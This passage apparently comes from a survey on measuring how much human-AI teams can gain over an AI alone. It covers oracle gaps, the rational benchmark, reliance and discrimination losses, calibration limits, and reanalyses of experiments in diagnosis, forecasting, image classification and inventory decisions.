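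A small average bias does not guarantee a reliable margin of error, so Shihab and colleagues also give an interval that accounts for the choice of reference. This deliberately cautious interval combines separate intervals for the oracle and every candidate reference. For eight models that answered 300 school science questions, the measured gap was 9.7 points. The ordinary 95% interval was 6.6 to 13.6 points, and their interval was 1.6 to 18.1 points.

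In the running example, their method would give an interval of about 5.5 to 14.5 points. Splitting the 1,000 cases in half would give about 7.4 to 12.6, and choosing the AI in advance would give 8.1 to 11.9. For one human and one AI, splitting the sample is therefore likely to be more useful than their wider, more cautious interval, even though it leaves only half the cases for measuring the gap.

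### Unrepresentative cases and people

An AI that saw some of the test questions during training may do much better on them than on new ones. Suppose the true gap is 10 points, but the AI has memorised the answers to 40% of the test. People cannot correct it on those questions, so the measured gap falls to 6 points, and a useful collaboration may look not worth pursuing. If the AI is the reference and its proposed partner is a second model, memorisation by the second model raises the measured gap, because that model supplies corrections it could not make on new cases.

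*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents a theoretical model of testing in which a question becomes less useful for telling models apart as developers or their models become more familiar with it. Keeping the test questions secret may not be enough. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that training tasks may closely resemble even held-out test tasks. Using the organisation's own cases from after the model's training data ends is safer. If the AI does much better on older public questions of similar difficulty than on these cases, the team should suspect memorisation.

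The same paper points out that benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work, such as unclear instructions. This omission could make the estimated gap too small if people know from experience what a vague request means and the AI does not, or too large if people find the messy cases as confusing as the AI does.

The estimate depends on who is tested as much as on which cases are used. In the running example, the human is right on two thirds of the AI's errors. If she is a senior expert and the ordinary staff who will do the job would be right on only 40%, the gap falls from 10 points to 6. If the staff have to answer in 30 seconds and are right on only 25%, it falls to 3.75 points. The test can also underestimate the gap, because paid volunteers with no experience of the work may do worse than the staff would. Even when the team tests the right people at their normal pace, the answers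 those people give on their own will not show how they respond once they see the AI's answers.

An average can also hide rare cases that matter more than all the others. Suppose that, in every 1,000 payments, reviewers could correct the AI on 20 small errors that cost £50 each and on 4 missed frauds that cost £50,000 each. The oracle gap is only 2.4 points, but perfect selection would save £201,000, of which £200,000 comes from the frauds. A random sample of 400 payments would have about a 20% chance of containing no such frauds. The team should sample extra costly cases, as it would for any important subgroup, and calculate the gap in money as well as in points.

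### Changing the task, the model or its settings

A gap measured on one task may not apply to another that looks similar. Hu's model had a gap of nearly 12 points on LiveCodeBench but 3 points on HumanEval+, an easier set of programming problems. The model made fewer errors on HumanEval+, and a smaller share of them were recoverable (19%, compared with 42%). Both gaps were measured on pools of five answers from the same model, with no human answers.

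The gap can also depend on how a single task is framed. Crosse and colleagues tried 16 versions of their dropout-prediction task, varying how long they observed students and how far ahead they predicted. The gap over the best single model ranged from 4.5 to 15.5 points.

The wording of the AI's instructions can also change the gap. Suppose better instructions would correct a third of the AI's errors in the running example, including 40 of the 100 recoverable cases, without causing new ones. The AI's score would rise from 85% to 90%, and the gap would fall from 10 points to 6. A team that measured the gap with the worse instructions would plan to pay people for some corrections it could get by improving the instructions.

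The team should improve the prompt on separate cases before measuring the gap, then try a few equally reasonable wordings. Shihab and colleagues planned for this by repeating their analysis with three prompts that had the same meaning and requiring their conclusions to hold across all three. If the gap is 10 points with one wording and 4 with another, the difference between wordings may matter more than the margin of error for either.

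Sampling settings mainly affect pools of several answers from one model. Hu notes that more varied sampling might produce more recoverable cases on the science questions. Raising the temperature also makes lucky guesses more likely, so the team should recalculate the chance baseline whenever it changes the temperature or the number of answers.

When the model changes, the team can run the new one on the same cases and fill in the four cells again, provided it has kept the cases, the answer key and the answers people gave without seeing the AI's. The human answers usually take the longest to collect, but they remain usable as long as the work and the staff stay much the same. The team should still add some new cases each time, because the old ones may be in the new model's training data.

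## How much can be gained without the answer key

A real team must use whatever evidence it has to choose between the human's answer and the AI's, and even a perfect reasoner with that evidence would usually do worse than the oracle selector.

In the running example, only the AI is right on 150 of the 1,000 questions, and only the human is right on 100. Suppose the team knows these totals but can't tell one disagreement from another. Siding with the AI is right on 60% of these 250 questions, so the best policy is always to follow it. Tossing a coin would get only 125 right. The team therefore can't do better than the AI, even though the oracle gap is 10 points.

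Now suppose the AI also reports whether it is confident.

| AI's confidence | Questions where exactly one side is right | AI right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Unsure | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The team does best by following the AI when the AI is confident and the human when it is not. This corrects 70 of the AI's errors and replaces 30 of its right answers with wrong ones, a gain of 4 points. The person in an earlier example who saw the AI's advice made the same 70 corrections and 30 mistakes. She could not have done better if she had only the AI's confidence to guide her.

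In general, let $s$ stand for what the team can observe about a case, such as "the AI is unsure". Let $h_s$ be the share of all cases that look like this and where only the human is right, and let $a_s$ be the same share for the AI. Then

$$\text{best gain over the AI} = \sum_s \max(0,\ h_s - a_s), \qquad \text{oracle gap} = \sum_s h_s.$$

More evidence can raise the best gain but never lower it. Suppose the human is very sure on 30 of the 150 questions where the AI is confident, and is right on 20 of them. Following her on those 30 as well adds a net 10 right answers, which brings the gain to 5 points. The gain reaches the full 10 points only if the evidence always shows which side is right.

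Evidence can also be informative and still have no value. If the AI were right on 95 of the 150 questions where it was confident and on 55 of the 100 where it was unsure, its confidence would help predict whether it was right. But the team would follow the AI in both cases, so knowing its confidence would not improve the team's accuracy.

### The rational benchmark

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this reasoning into a way of judging experiments. (They are a different group from the Guo, Wu and Yiu whose predictions of team accuracy appeared earlier.) They define three quantities:

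- The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the better side, 85% in the example.
- The *rational benchmark* is the best expected score of someone who picks one of the two answers on each case, knowing exactly how likely each side is to be right given the evidence. With the AI's confidence as the only evidence, it is 89%.
- The *value of rational complementation* is the difference between them, 4 points.

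A team that scores 86% has captured only 10% of the oracle gap but 25% of the gain possible with its evidence. The second figure is a fairer measure of how well the team used that evidence.

In their framework, the evidence includes both answers and everything about the case that the person can see. An explanation of the AI's answer therefore cannot raise the benchmark, because a perfect reasoner could work out everything in it from the case and the answer. It can only help real people get closer to the benchmark.

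Guo and colleagues also divide the shortfall into two parts. They start with the *reliance level*, how often a person follows the AI when the two answers differ. Suppose a person overrides the AI on 50 of the 250 questions in the table, 40 where it is unsure and 10 where it is confident. She then gets about 860 of the 1,000 questions right.

A perfect reasoner who could also override the AI only 50 times would use every override where the AI was unsure, and would get 870 right. Without that restriction, the perfect reasoner would override it 100 times and get 890 right. The person's shortfall of 3 points therefore has two parts:

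- *Reliance loss* is the 2 points between 890 and 870. She followed the AI too often.
- *Discrimination loss* is the 1 point between 870 and 860. She chose some of the wrong questions on which to override it.

Guo and colleagues divide both by the value of rational complementation, which gives 50% and 25% here.

Trusting the AI the right amount is not enough. If she overrode the AI exactly 100 times, but 40 of those overrides were on questions where it was confident, she would gain nothing over the AI. All of her shortfall would then be discrimination loss, and telling her to trust the AI more or less would not help.

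It also shows a problem with the usual measures of over-reliance and under-reliance. In the example, the perfect reasoner accepts 30 wrong answers and rejects 30 right ones, so these measures would record 60 failures by someone who made the best possible use of the evidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the measures can also contradict each other. A team doing worse than the AI alone suggests that people rely on it too little, but several studies traced most of the loss to people accepting its wrong answers.

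### How to estimate the benchmark

When there are only a few kinds of evidence, as in the table, a team can estimate the benchmark by grouping past cases by evidence and checking which side was right more often in each group. This is unreliable when the groups are small, because one side will often be ahead by luck.

Suppose the team randomly groups the 250 questions on which exactly one side was right, then picks the better side in each group. The grouping carries no information, so the true gain is zero. But the apparent gain will average about 1.1 points with groups of ten, 2.5 with groups of five, and 4 with pairs. If every question forms its own group, the apparent gain is 10 points and the estimated benchmark equals the oracle selector's score, because the "best choice" for each question is then the answer that turned out to be right.

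In real data, two medical records or legal questions are rarely identical, so Guo and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on the possible gain. For the upper bound, they treat the recorded cases as if they were all the possible cases, which overfits. For the lower bound, they use a clustering program to merge similar cases into a limited number of groups and then find the better side in each. Merging discards some evidence, so the result tends to be too low. They choose the number of groups by checking that gains measured on one part of the data also appear in another.

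A team can estimate the same bounds from its own records. If the upper bound is close to the baseline, better use of the evidence cannot help much. A high upper bound is only weak evidence of a possible gain unless the lower bound is also well above the baseline.

### Three experiments re-examined

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three published experiments. They used the upper bound for the main analysis and found that their conclusions held when they used the merged groups instead.

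In the first experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw an explanation or the AI's accuracy. All of these groups did worse than the AI alone. The reanalysis found that they could hardly have beaten it, because the rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's score. This finding is the most secure, since the main analysis would, if anything, have overestimated the benchmark. People also overrode the AI so often that they would have done worse than it even if they had chosen the best reviews to override it on.

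People who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw highlighted words, and the two groups had similar reliance losses. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was more reliable than they were. It is unclear how it could have done so, since the figure was the same for every review.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided such a mismatch by choosing an AI about as accurate as the participants. One of their tasks used multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test. People working with the AI scored higher than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their scores further. Bansal's group suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much.

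The reanalysis also finds that people followed the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Their performance was only a small part of the way from the baseline to the benchmark, and nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. People therefore needed help recognising which questions the AI was likely to get wrong, and a general warning to trust it less would have done little good.

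In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others gave their own prediction first and could then revise it. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. But the baseline was slightly higher for those who saw the AI's prediction immediately, so with the same accuracy they had achieved less of the possible improvement. Answering first reduced reliance loss and slightly increased discrimination loss. It seems to have helped people judge how much to trust the AI overall, but not when to trust it.

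The third result needs more caution than the others. Participants gave a probability as well as a yes-or-no prediction. Someone who thinks the risk is 30% and sees an AI estimate of 60% may settle on 45%, but the rational decision-maker in this framework can only pick 30% or 60%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't suit answers on a continuous scale, for which the benchmark is not a true upper limit.

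### What each piece of information is worth

The same approach can show which information people are failing to use. Information has value only if it leads to a better decision. Ziyang Guo's group illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella, assigning a loss of 100 to getting wet, 50 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day, and 0 to anything else. If it rains on 30% of days, the best fixed policy is to leave the umbrella at home, with an average loss of 30.

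Suppose a forecast gives half the days a 50% chance of rain and the other half a 10% chance. Carrying the umbrella only on the 50% days reduces the average cost to 17.5, so the forecast is worth 12.5 a day. If the two chances were instead 32% and 28%, the forecast would be worth nothing, because carrying the umbrella lowers the average cost only when the chance of rain is above one third.

In human-AI decisions, the useful question is what a piece of information adds to the decisions people already make. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, which the section on estimating the gap introduced, calculates this in three steps:

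1. Train one program to predict the right answer from the person's decision alone, and another to predict it from the decision and the new information together.
2. For each case, find the best choice according to each program.
3. Average the difference in payoff between the two choices.

If the person has already made full use of the information, the difference will be close to zero. As with the benchmark, the programs must predict cases they were not trained on, or the difference will overstate the information's value. The calculation also works in reverse, with the AI's prediction as the starting point and the person's decision as the new information. A team that already has an AI should use this version, because it measures what the person would add.

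Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, applied an earlier version to an experiment on spotting deepfakes (videos manipulated by software). Participants estimated the probability that a video was fake, saw the prediction of an AI that was 65% accurate, and could then revise their estimate. They measured how much seven visible features, such as blurriness or a flickering face, could still have improved each set of judgements.

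Most features would have added less to the AI's predictions than to people's, so the AI was already making better use of them. Of the seven features, flickering faces would have added the most to people's predictions and the least to the AI's. Even after people saw the AI's prediction, flicker would have added far more to their predictions than to the AI's. A team could train people to look for flicker, but that would make their predictions more like the AI's and might not help them correct its mistakes.

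A feature can also be useless by itself but decisive when combined with others, like the random bits in Salahshour's example. Guo, Hartline and colleagues handle this by averaging what each feature adds to every possible combination of the others. If the right answer is "yes" exactly when two random yes-or-no clues differ, the pair raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and each clue gets credit for 25 percentage points. The method works only for recorded features. It also gives credit to any feature that predicts the answer in the data, including ones a team may not want reviewers to use, such as whether the video shows a person with dark skin.

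The later paper uses the same idea to design explanations. Ordinary feature-based explanations show which features of a case pushed the AI towards its prediction. The new ones show which features account for what the prediction adds to the person's own judgement. In a crowdsourced experiment, people who saw both kinds reduced their errors more than people who saw only the ordinary kind or none. The reduction was relative to people working alone, so it does not show that people who saw both kinds beat the AI.

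### Why confidence scores are not enough

In the opening example, the team knew how often each side was right when the AI was unsure. Without such records, it might follow whichever side is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this is not safe even if both sides are *calibrated*, meaning that things they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time.

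The theorem covers yes-or-no questions and any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into an answer. Unless the rule essentially always defers to the same side, it will do worse than the less accurate side in some situation. The constructed case below has 1,200 questions.

| Questions | Human's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 40% | 40 |
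| 500 | 90% | 100% | 500 |
| 100 | 40% | 90% | 40 |
| 500 | 100% | 90% | 500 |

Both sides are calibrated. For example, the human gives "yes" a 90% probability on 600 questions, and the answer is "yes" on 540 of them. Each side alone answers 1,100 questions correctly, or 91.7%. But when they disagree, the more confident side is right only 40% of the time, so following it gives 1,080 correct answers, or 90%. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. A 90% probability can be accurate across all the questions where one side gives it, but badly wrong on the subset where the other side disagrees.

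A team with records of both sides on the same questions would notice this and follow the less confident side, getting 1,120 right, or 93.3%. With the same answers and confidence scores, using the records would turn a loss of 1.7 points into a gain of 1.7 points. The oracle gap is 8.3 points, so the team would still miss most of it.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it cannot be used to estimate how often sensible rules fail. It also has an exception for certainty, because a calibrated side that is 100% confident is always right, whatever the other side thinks. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one side make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes. This should do little harm, but it will correct few errors if obvious mistakes are rare.

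They find that other methods of combining judgements succeed when errors are independent or when there is data on how the human and the AI behave together. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes the theorem as one about rules that use only overall accuracy, but it also covers rules that use a separate probability for every case.

Campagner and colleagues examine several simple rules for the independent case, including one that diagnoses a disease only if both the doctor and the AI do. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that the doctor classifies 80% of each group, ill and healthy, correctly and the AI 85%. If their errors are independent within each group, the rule gets about 956 patients right, compared with 850 for the AI alone and 970 for the oracle selector. When the disease is rare, most disagreements are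 false alarms, so whichever of the two diagnosed it is probably wrong.

Declaring every patient healthy would get 950 right, which makes this gain of almost 11 points less impressive. A baseline chosen only from the doctor and the AI leaves out this option, so a team dealing with rare cases should include "always give the most common answer" among its baselines. It should also consider how much harm each kind of error does. The consensus rule misses 16 of the 50 ill patients, while the AI alone misses only 7 or 8.

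### Correlated errors and unproven models

Error correlation limits the oracle gap and can also limit how much of it a perfect reasoner could realise. Dongxin Guo and colleagues, whose 2026 predictions of team accuracy appeared earlier, make a stronger claim: above a certain error correlation, no rule based on the two sides' answers and confidence can beat the better side. There are good reasons to doubt this claim.

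Under the impossibility theorem, every such rule does strictly worse than the better side above the threshold. But always following the better side is such a rule, and its gain is exactly zero, as the theorem itself states. The theorem could therefore show at most that the best gain is zero.

The formula for the threshold is also unreliable at useful levels of accuracy. For two sides with the same accuracy $a$, it reduces to $a^2/(1-a)$. At 50% accuracy, the threshold is 0.5. At 80%, the formula gives 3.2, but the paper's text gives 0.8. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only near chance accuracy. Above about 62% accuracy, the formula's threshold exceeds 1, the highest possible correlation, so it rules nothing out.

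A threshold of 0.8 would not be a real barrier either. The paper assumes that each side has evidence with normally distributed noise. Suppose the two sides are equally accurate and their noise is jointly normal with correlation $r$. Adding their evidence doubles the signal but multiplies the noise by only $\sqrt{2(1+r)}$, which is less than 2 unless the noise is identical. In every other case, the sum is more accurate than either side alone. For two sides that are each 80% accurate with an error correlation of 0.8, the sum would be right about 80.2% of the time. The oracle gap for that pair is 3.2 points, so a perfect reasoner could gain less than a tenth of that.

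The data fit this gradual decline as well as they fit a threshold. The average gain of 4.2 points mentioned earlier was for pairs below the paper's threshold. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.8, which is consistent with no gain or a small one. Gains were also larger when one side's confidence was a much better guide to its accuracy than the other's. The third of pairs with the largest difference gained 5.8 points, and the third with the smallest gained 2.1. A team can reasonably conclude that highly correlated errors leave little to gain, but the formula does not justify ruling out a collaboration.

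Correlation matters more when nobody knows how good the AI is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a scientist who can easily ask an AI to forecast the results of hundreds of experiments but can run only a few. She can see how often the AI's forecasts resemble her own, but she doesn't know how accurate they are. Byun and Wilder ask when using them is guaranteed to reduce her expected squared error.

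If she knew how both sets of forecasts related to the truth, the AI would help whenever it contained anything that her own forecasts lacked, even if their errors were positively correlated. Without that knowledge, she must allow for every relationship she considers possible. Let $\delta$ be the lowest covariance she thinks possible between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and $\gamma$ the highest she thinks possible between its errors and hers. When errors are normally distributed, she can guarantee an improvement only if

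$$\gamma < \delta \times \text{the share of variation in her own forecasts that is noise}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.4 and half the variation in her forecasts is noise, she can tolerate an error covariance of up to 0.2. If only a tenth is noise, the limit falls to 0.04. A good forecaster can therefore tolerate less error covariance with an unproven AI than a poor forecaster can. If the errors are negatively correlated or uncorrelated, the condition holds for any imperfect forecaster, as long as she is sure that the AI has some skill.

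Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.216 on 43 social-science survey experiments, where the task was to predict the size of an effect. Their cautious method of combining forecasts brought no improvement on ForecastBench but reduced squared error on the survey experiments by about 3%.

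Instructions meant to make the models' errors less like people's produced a negative correlation between the two sets of errors in only one of the twelve combinations of instruction and task. In that case, asking the model to argue against the obvious view on the survey experiments changed the correlation to −0.338 and reduced the combined error by about 6%, even though the model's own forecasts became less accurate.

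The figure of 0.963 can't be compared with the error correlations in earlier sections, which are based on whether answers were right or wrong. It is based on the signed difference between forecast and outcome, so two people who say "50%" to everything have perfectly correlated errors because they face the same outcomes. The human forecasts on ForecastBench also had an average squared error of 0.514. If the outcomes were coded as 0 or 1, saying "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, so something may have been unusual about the forecasts or their scoring. The survey experiments are better evidence. All of these improvements are measured against the human forecasts after those forecasts have been adjusted to be as accurate as possible.

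### When the human gives only an answer

An AI can usually report a probability for each possible answer, while a person often gives only the answer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. Suppose a doctor can tell cases that are 95% likely to be benign from cases that are 60% likely, but the form only lets her write "benign". No method of combining her answer with the AI's can fully recover that distinction unless the AI's output happens to reveal it. The missing information could come from her reported confidence, or from several equally well-informed people answering the same case.

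A bare answer can also mislead the team if the person and the AI use the same information. Combining their separate records by the multiplication method described earlier then counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the AI correctly gives a 70% chance of "yes", and the person, who knows nothing that the AI doesn't, is right 80% of the time whichever answer is correct. The method raises the probability of "yes" to 90% if she says "yes" and lowers it to 37% if she says "no". In the second case the team switches to "no", which is wrong 70% of the time.

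Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this in a set of nearly 29,000 human image classifications. They adjusted an image classifier to make its probabilities more or less accurate and combined each version with the human labels. The version with the most accurate probabilities never gave the best combination. They then simulated doctors examining skin lesions. When the simulated doctor saw only the patient's age, the patient's sex and the lesion's location, none of which the classifier saw, the most accurate probabilities gave the best combination. A team using this method should therefore look for people whose information is separate from the classifier's.

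Another problem arises when the person knows something the system doesn't, and the system must decide who answers before the person has looked at the case. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of a certain type of case. A doctor is right on 90% of those where she remembers the patient's history and 30% of the rest. If she remembers half of them, she is right on 60% overall, so a system that sees only the type of case will always choose the AI. A system that knew which patients she remembered would send her those and raise accuracy from 70% to 80%. No amount of training data can close this gap while the system can't observe what she knows, but asking her whether she remembers the patient would close it.

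## How much human-AI teams gain in experiments

People generally do better with a high-performing AI than alone, but in the vast majority of experiments the team still does worse than the AI alone, according to Hemmer and colleagues. Baek and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, as evidence that human-AI teams frequently fail to beat the better of the human and the AI working independently.

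Comparing a team with its better member doesn't show why the team failed to beat that member. There may have been no oracle gap to close, or the gap may have been large but the team made a new mistake for every one it corrected. To distinguish these cases, researchers need the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the team's answer on every case.

### Two experiments that changed the size of the gap

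Hemmer and colleagues collected all three in two online experiments. In both, people answered alone, saw the AI's answer and then gave the team's final answer.

In the first experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI based its estimates on each house's location, floor area, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half the participants saw only these facts. The others also saw a photograph, which the AI did not have. The table shows the average error per house, with capture calculated from the published figures.

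| | Facts only | Facts and photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Oracle gap over the AI | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Gain over the AI | $2,985 | $15,071 |
| Capture | 7% | 24% |

Without the photograph, the team's gain over the AI was small enough to be due to chance. With it, the team clearly beat the AI, even though people's own estimates were much worse than the AI's. The photograph widened the oracle gap by about $19,000 and increased the team's gain by about $12,000.

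Hemmer and colleagues report higher shares, 34% and 45%, because they count only the houses where the person's own estimate was better than the AI's. On the other houses, people often moved the AI's estimate further from the truth. The photograph helped people correct more of the AI's errors but did not prevent these losses in accuracy, which averaged $11,483 per house without it and $12,789 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

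In the second experiment, 144 people identified the main object in 15 photographs from an existing data set of images distorted with visual noise. Each person worked with one of two AIs, both of which got 4 of the 15 wrong. One was an ordinary image classifier. Hemmer and colleagues trained the other, which they call the "complementary" AI, to do well on images that people find difficult. Its errors fell mostly on images that people could recognise.

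| | Ordinary AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Team | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| Oracle selector | 79.7% | 98.1% |
| Oracle gap over the AI | 6.4 points | 24.8 points |
| Gain over the AI | 1.9 points | 12.1 points |
| Capture | 30% | 49% |

The individual accuracies are almost the same in both columns, but the gap is nearly four times as large with the complementary AI. The error correlation works out to about 0.61 with the ordinary AI and −0.30 with the complementary one. Both teams beat their AI by a statistically significant margin, but the gain was six times as large with the complementary AI.

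People corrected 58% of the recoverable cases with the ordinary AI and 89% with the complementary one. But they also had more chances to reject a correct answer from the complementary AI, because the share of cases where only the AI was right rose from about 10% to 28%. The team's final answer was wrong in more than a third of those cases, so capture was only 49% despite the high correction rate.

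Because Hemmer and colleagues chose the 15 images so that the two AIs would be equally accurate and make different errors, the 24.8-point gap does not show how large a gap this kind of training usually produces. On the full set of test images, the complementary AI was wrong 33.75% of the time and the ordinary one 26.66%. An organisation choosing between them would have to weigh the complementary AI's larger gap against its lower accuracy.

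The high capture also rests on only four AI errors. People working alone recognised the object in those four images 93% of the time, so they may have been confident enough to override the AI. A gap of the same size might have produced a smaller gain if the images had been harder for people.

### Similar behaviour with two different AIs

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b as an assistant, both now old models. Workers answered alone, saw the assistant's response and answered again.

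Kong and colleagues used the 2,199 pairs of answers for which the assistant had clearly recommended one option. Their published counts are enough to calculate how often the workers corrected each AI's wrong answers and how often they changed its right answers to wrong ones.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Team | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| AI errors that the team put right | 51 of 135 (38%) | 74 of 221 (33%) |
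| Right AI answers that the team lost | 89 of 1,025 (9%) | 66 of 818 (8%) |
| Gain over the AI | −3.3 points | +0.8 points |

The workers treated the two AIs nearly the same way. They lowered the score with GPT-4o because it made fewer errors for them to correct and gave more right answers that they could change to wrong ones. With Llama, they corrected slightly more answers than they made wrong, and the small gain could be due to chance.

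Across both AIs, workers corrected 35% of the errors and lost 8.4% of the right answers. At those rates, they would improve on an AI only if it got more than roughly 19% of the questions wrong. GPT-4o got 12% wrong and Llama 21%. This calculation assumes that the workers would behave the same way with any AI, and two AIs are too few to establish that.

Kong and colleagues don't report how often only the worker's first answer was right, but their other figures give an upper limit. Workers and GPT-4o initially disagreed on about 44% of the questions, and GPT-4o was about 28 percentage points more accurate than the unaided workers. That 28-point difference is the share of questions only GPT-4o got right minus the share only the worker got right. Since the two shares can't add up to more than 44%, the worker's share is at most about 8%. The oracle gap is therefore at most about 8 points, which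 is the most the team could have gained over GPT-4o alone by choosing between the two answers. The team lost 3.3 points instead.

The same calculation gives a maximum gap of 12 or 13 points over Llama, so the gain of 0.8 points was at least 6% of the gap. If all of the corrections were on questions that the workers had first answered correctly, the gain was at most 11% of the gap.

Both AIs made workers much more accurate. Overall, accuracy rose from 61% when workers answered alone to 82% with AI help, and the gain was 8.1 points larger with GPT-4o than with Llama. Kong and colleagues tested whether this difference came from the AIs or from how people used them. They pooled the data from both AIs and calculated how often the final answer was right for each of the four combinations of a right or wrong worker and a right or wrong AI. They then applied these four rates to each AI's own mix of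 cases.

This reproduced about 93% of the difference between the two improvements, with a 95% interval of 68% to 148%. In a separate test, workers showed no sign of responding differently to the two AIs once the researchers allowed for who was right. The four cells and how people behave in each were therefore enough to explain most of the difference. But Kong and colleagues calculated the rates from the same answers they were trying to explain. A harder test would use the rates from these two AIs to predict the results with a third.

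### Doctors with a diagnostic AI

Experts with an AI's help can also do worse than the AI alone. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, a language-model system that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormone and related disorders. PULSE's first choice was correct in 47 cases (57%). Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, read PULSE's output and then diagnosed them again. All five improved, but their final scores ranged from 39 to 46 cases, below PULSE's 47.

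Huang and colleagues sort the cases into the four groups used to calculate the oracle gap: both right, only the doctor right, only PULSE right, and both wrong. But they use the doctors' answers after seeing PULSE's output, so the groups can't show how large the gap was beforehand. They do show that each specialist's final diagnosis was right on at most 3 of the 35 cases PULSE got wrong, and wrong on between 4 and 10 of the 47 cases PULSE got right.

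A senior specialist working without PULSE got 54 cases right. Huang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.25 for the difference between this doctor and PULSE. If they used an exact McNemar test, as they did for another comparison of the same pair, only one 2×2 table of right and wrong answers fits the figures.

| | Senior specialist right | Senior specialist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **PULSE right** | 37 | 10 |
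| **PULSE wrong** | 17 | 18 |

An oracle selector would have got 64 cases right, a gap of 10 cases (12 points) over the specialist and 17 cases (21 points) over PULSE. The unaided specialist was right on about half of the cases PULSE got wrong, although this doctor was much more experienced than the five who read PULSE's output. Huang and colleagues did not test the senior specialist with PULSE, so the study does not show how much of that gap the pair could have closed.

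Six other doctors, three junior specialists and three residents, saw PULSE's output from the start. They agreed with it less. In their final diagnoses, each doctor was right on 3 to 14 of the cases PULSE got wrong, and wrong on 6 to 20 of the cases it got right. Their scores ranged from 45% to 62%, and the best, a resident, beat PULSE by 4 cases.

This is surprising, because answering first might seem to better preserve people's independent judgement. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who saw the AI's suggestions before answering supplied fewer corrections than people who never saw them. But Huang and colleagues compared small groups of different doctors, and a lead of 4 cases out of 82 could easily be luck, so their results don't show which order works better.

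### An inventory game in which the team won

Human-AI collaboration succeeded more clearly in Baek and colleagues' inventory game. Players repeatedly decided how much stock to order, without knowing future demand or exactly when deliveries would arrive. Each of the 69 participants played three games, one under each arrangement below. The scores are profits on a common scale.

| Who decided | Average score |
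|---|---|
| The person, with a standard formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| The person, with a language model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |
| The language model, with occasional guidance from the person | 0.464 |
| The language model alone | 0.482 |

The language model also saw the formula's recommendation in every arrangement. When people made the final decision with the model's advice, they scored about 10% more than the better of the person and the model working separately. The person in the first row, which serves as the "human alone" condition, already had the formula's help, so the improvement is over someone with ordinary planning software rather than someone with no help.

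Orders are not simply right or wrong, so the four cells do not apply. A rough equivalent of the oracle selector would choose, for each person, either that person or the language model, whichever would earn more over a whole game. Baek and colleagues' estimates for the three products imply that the teams beat even this selector by about 0.02 on average. The advantage was statistically clear for only one product, and for another the estimate was slightly negative.

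Results can exceed this limit because the person could adjust every order, while the selector could only choose between two complete games. In one game, for example, some deliveries never arrived, but the language model sometimes kept counting them as stock on the way. People ordered more to make up for this error.

When the language model made the decisions and people could only offer guidance every four periods, the team did no better than the model alone. The same participants produced a substantial gain when they had the final say, so a low score under one arrangement doesn't prove that people have nothing to add.

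### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

When a person gives up a right answer after seeing a wrong one, the team loses a correction that the oracle selector would have made. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a study in which this effect was severe. In the study, 450 nursing students and about a dozen licensed nurses reviewed past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient, with or without an AI's prediction of whether the patient would need emergency attention.

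On their own, the nurses and the AI seemed to have complementary strengths, and nurses easily handled some cases that the AI got wrong. With the AI's help, nurses did 53% to 67% better when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well unaided nurses told emergencies from other cases, so a loss of about 100% means that nurses could barely tell them apart.

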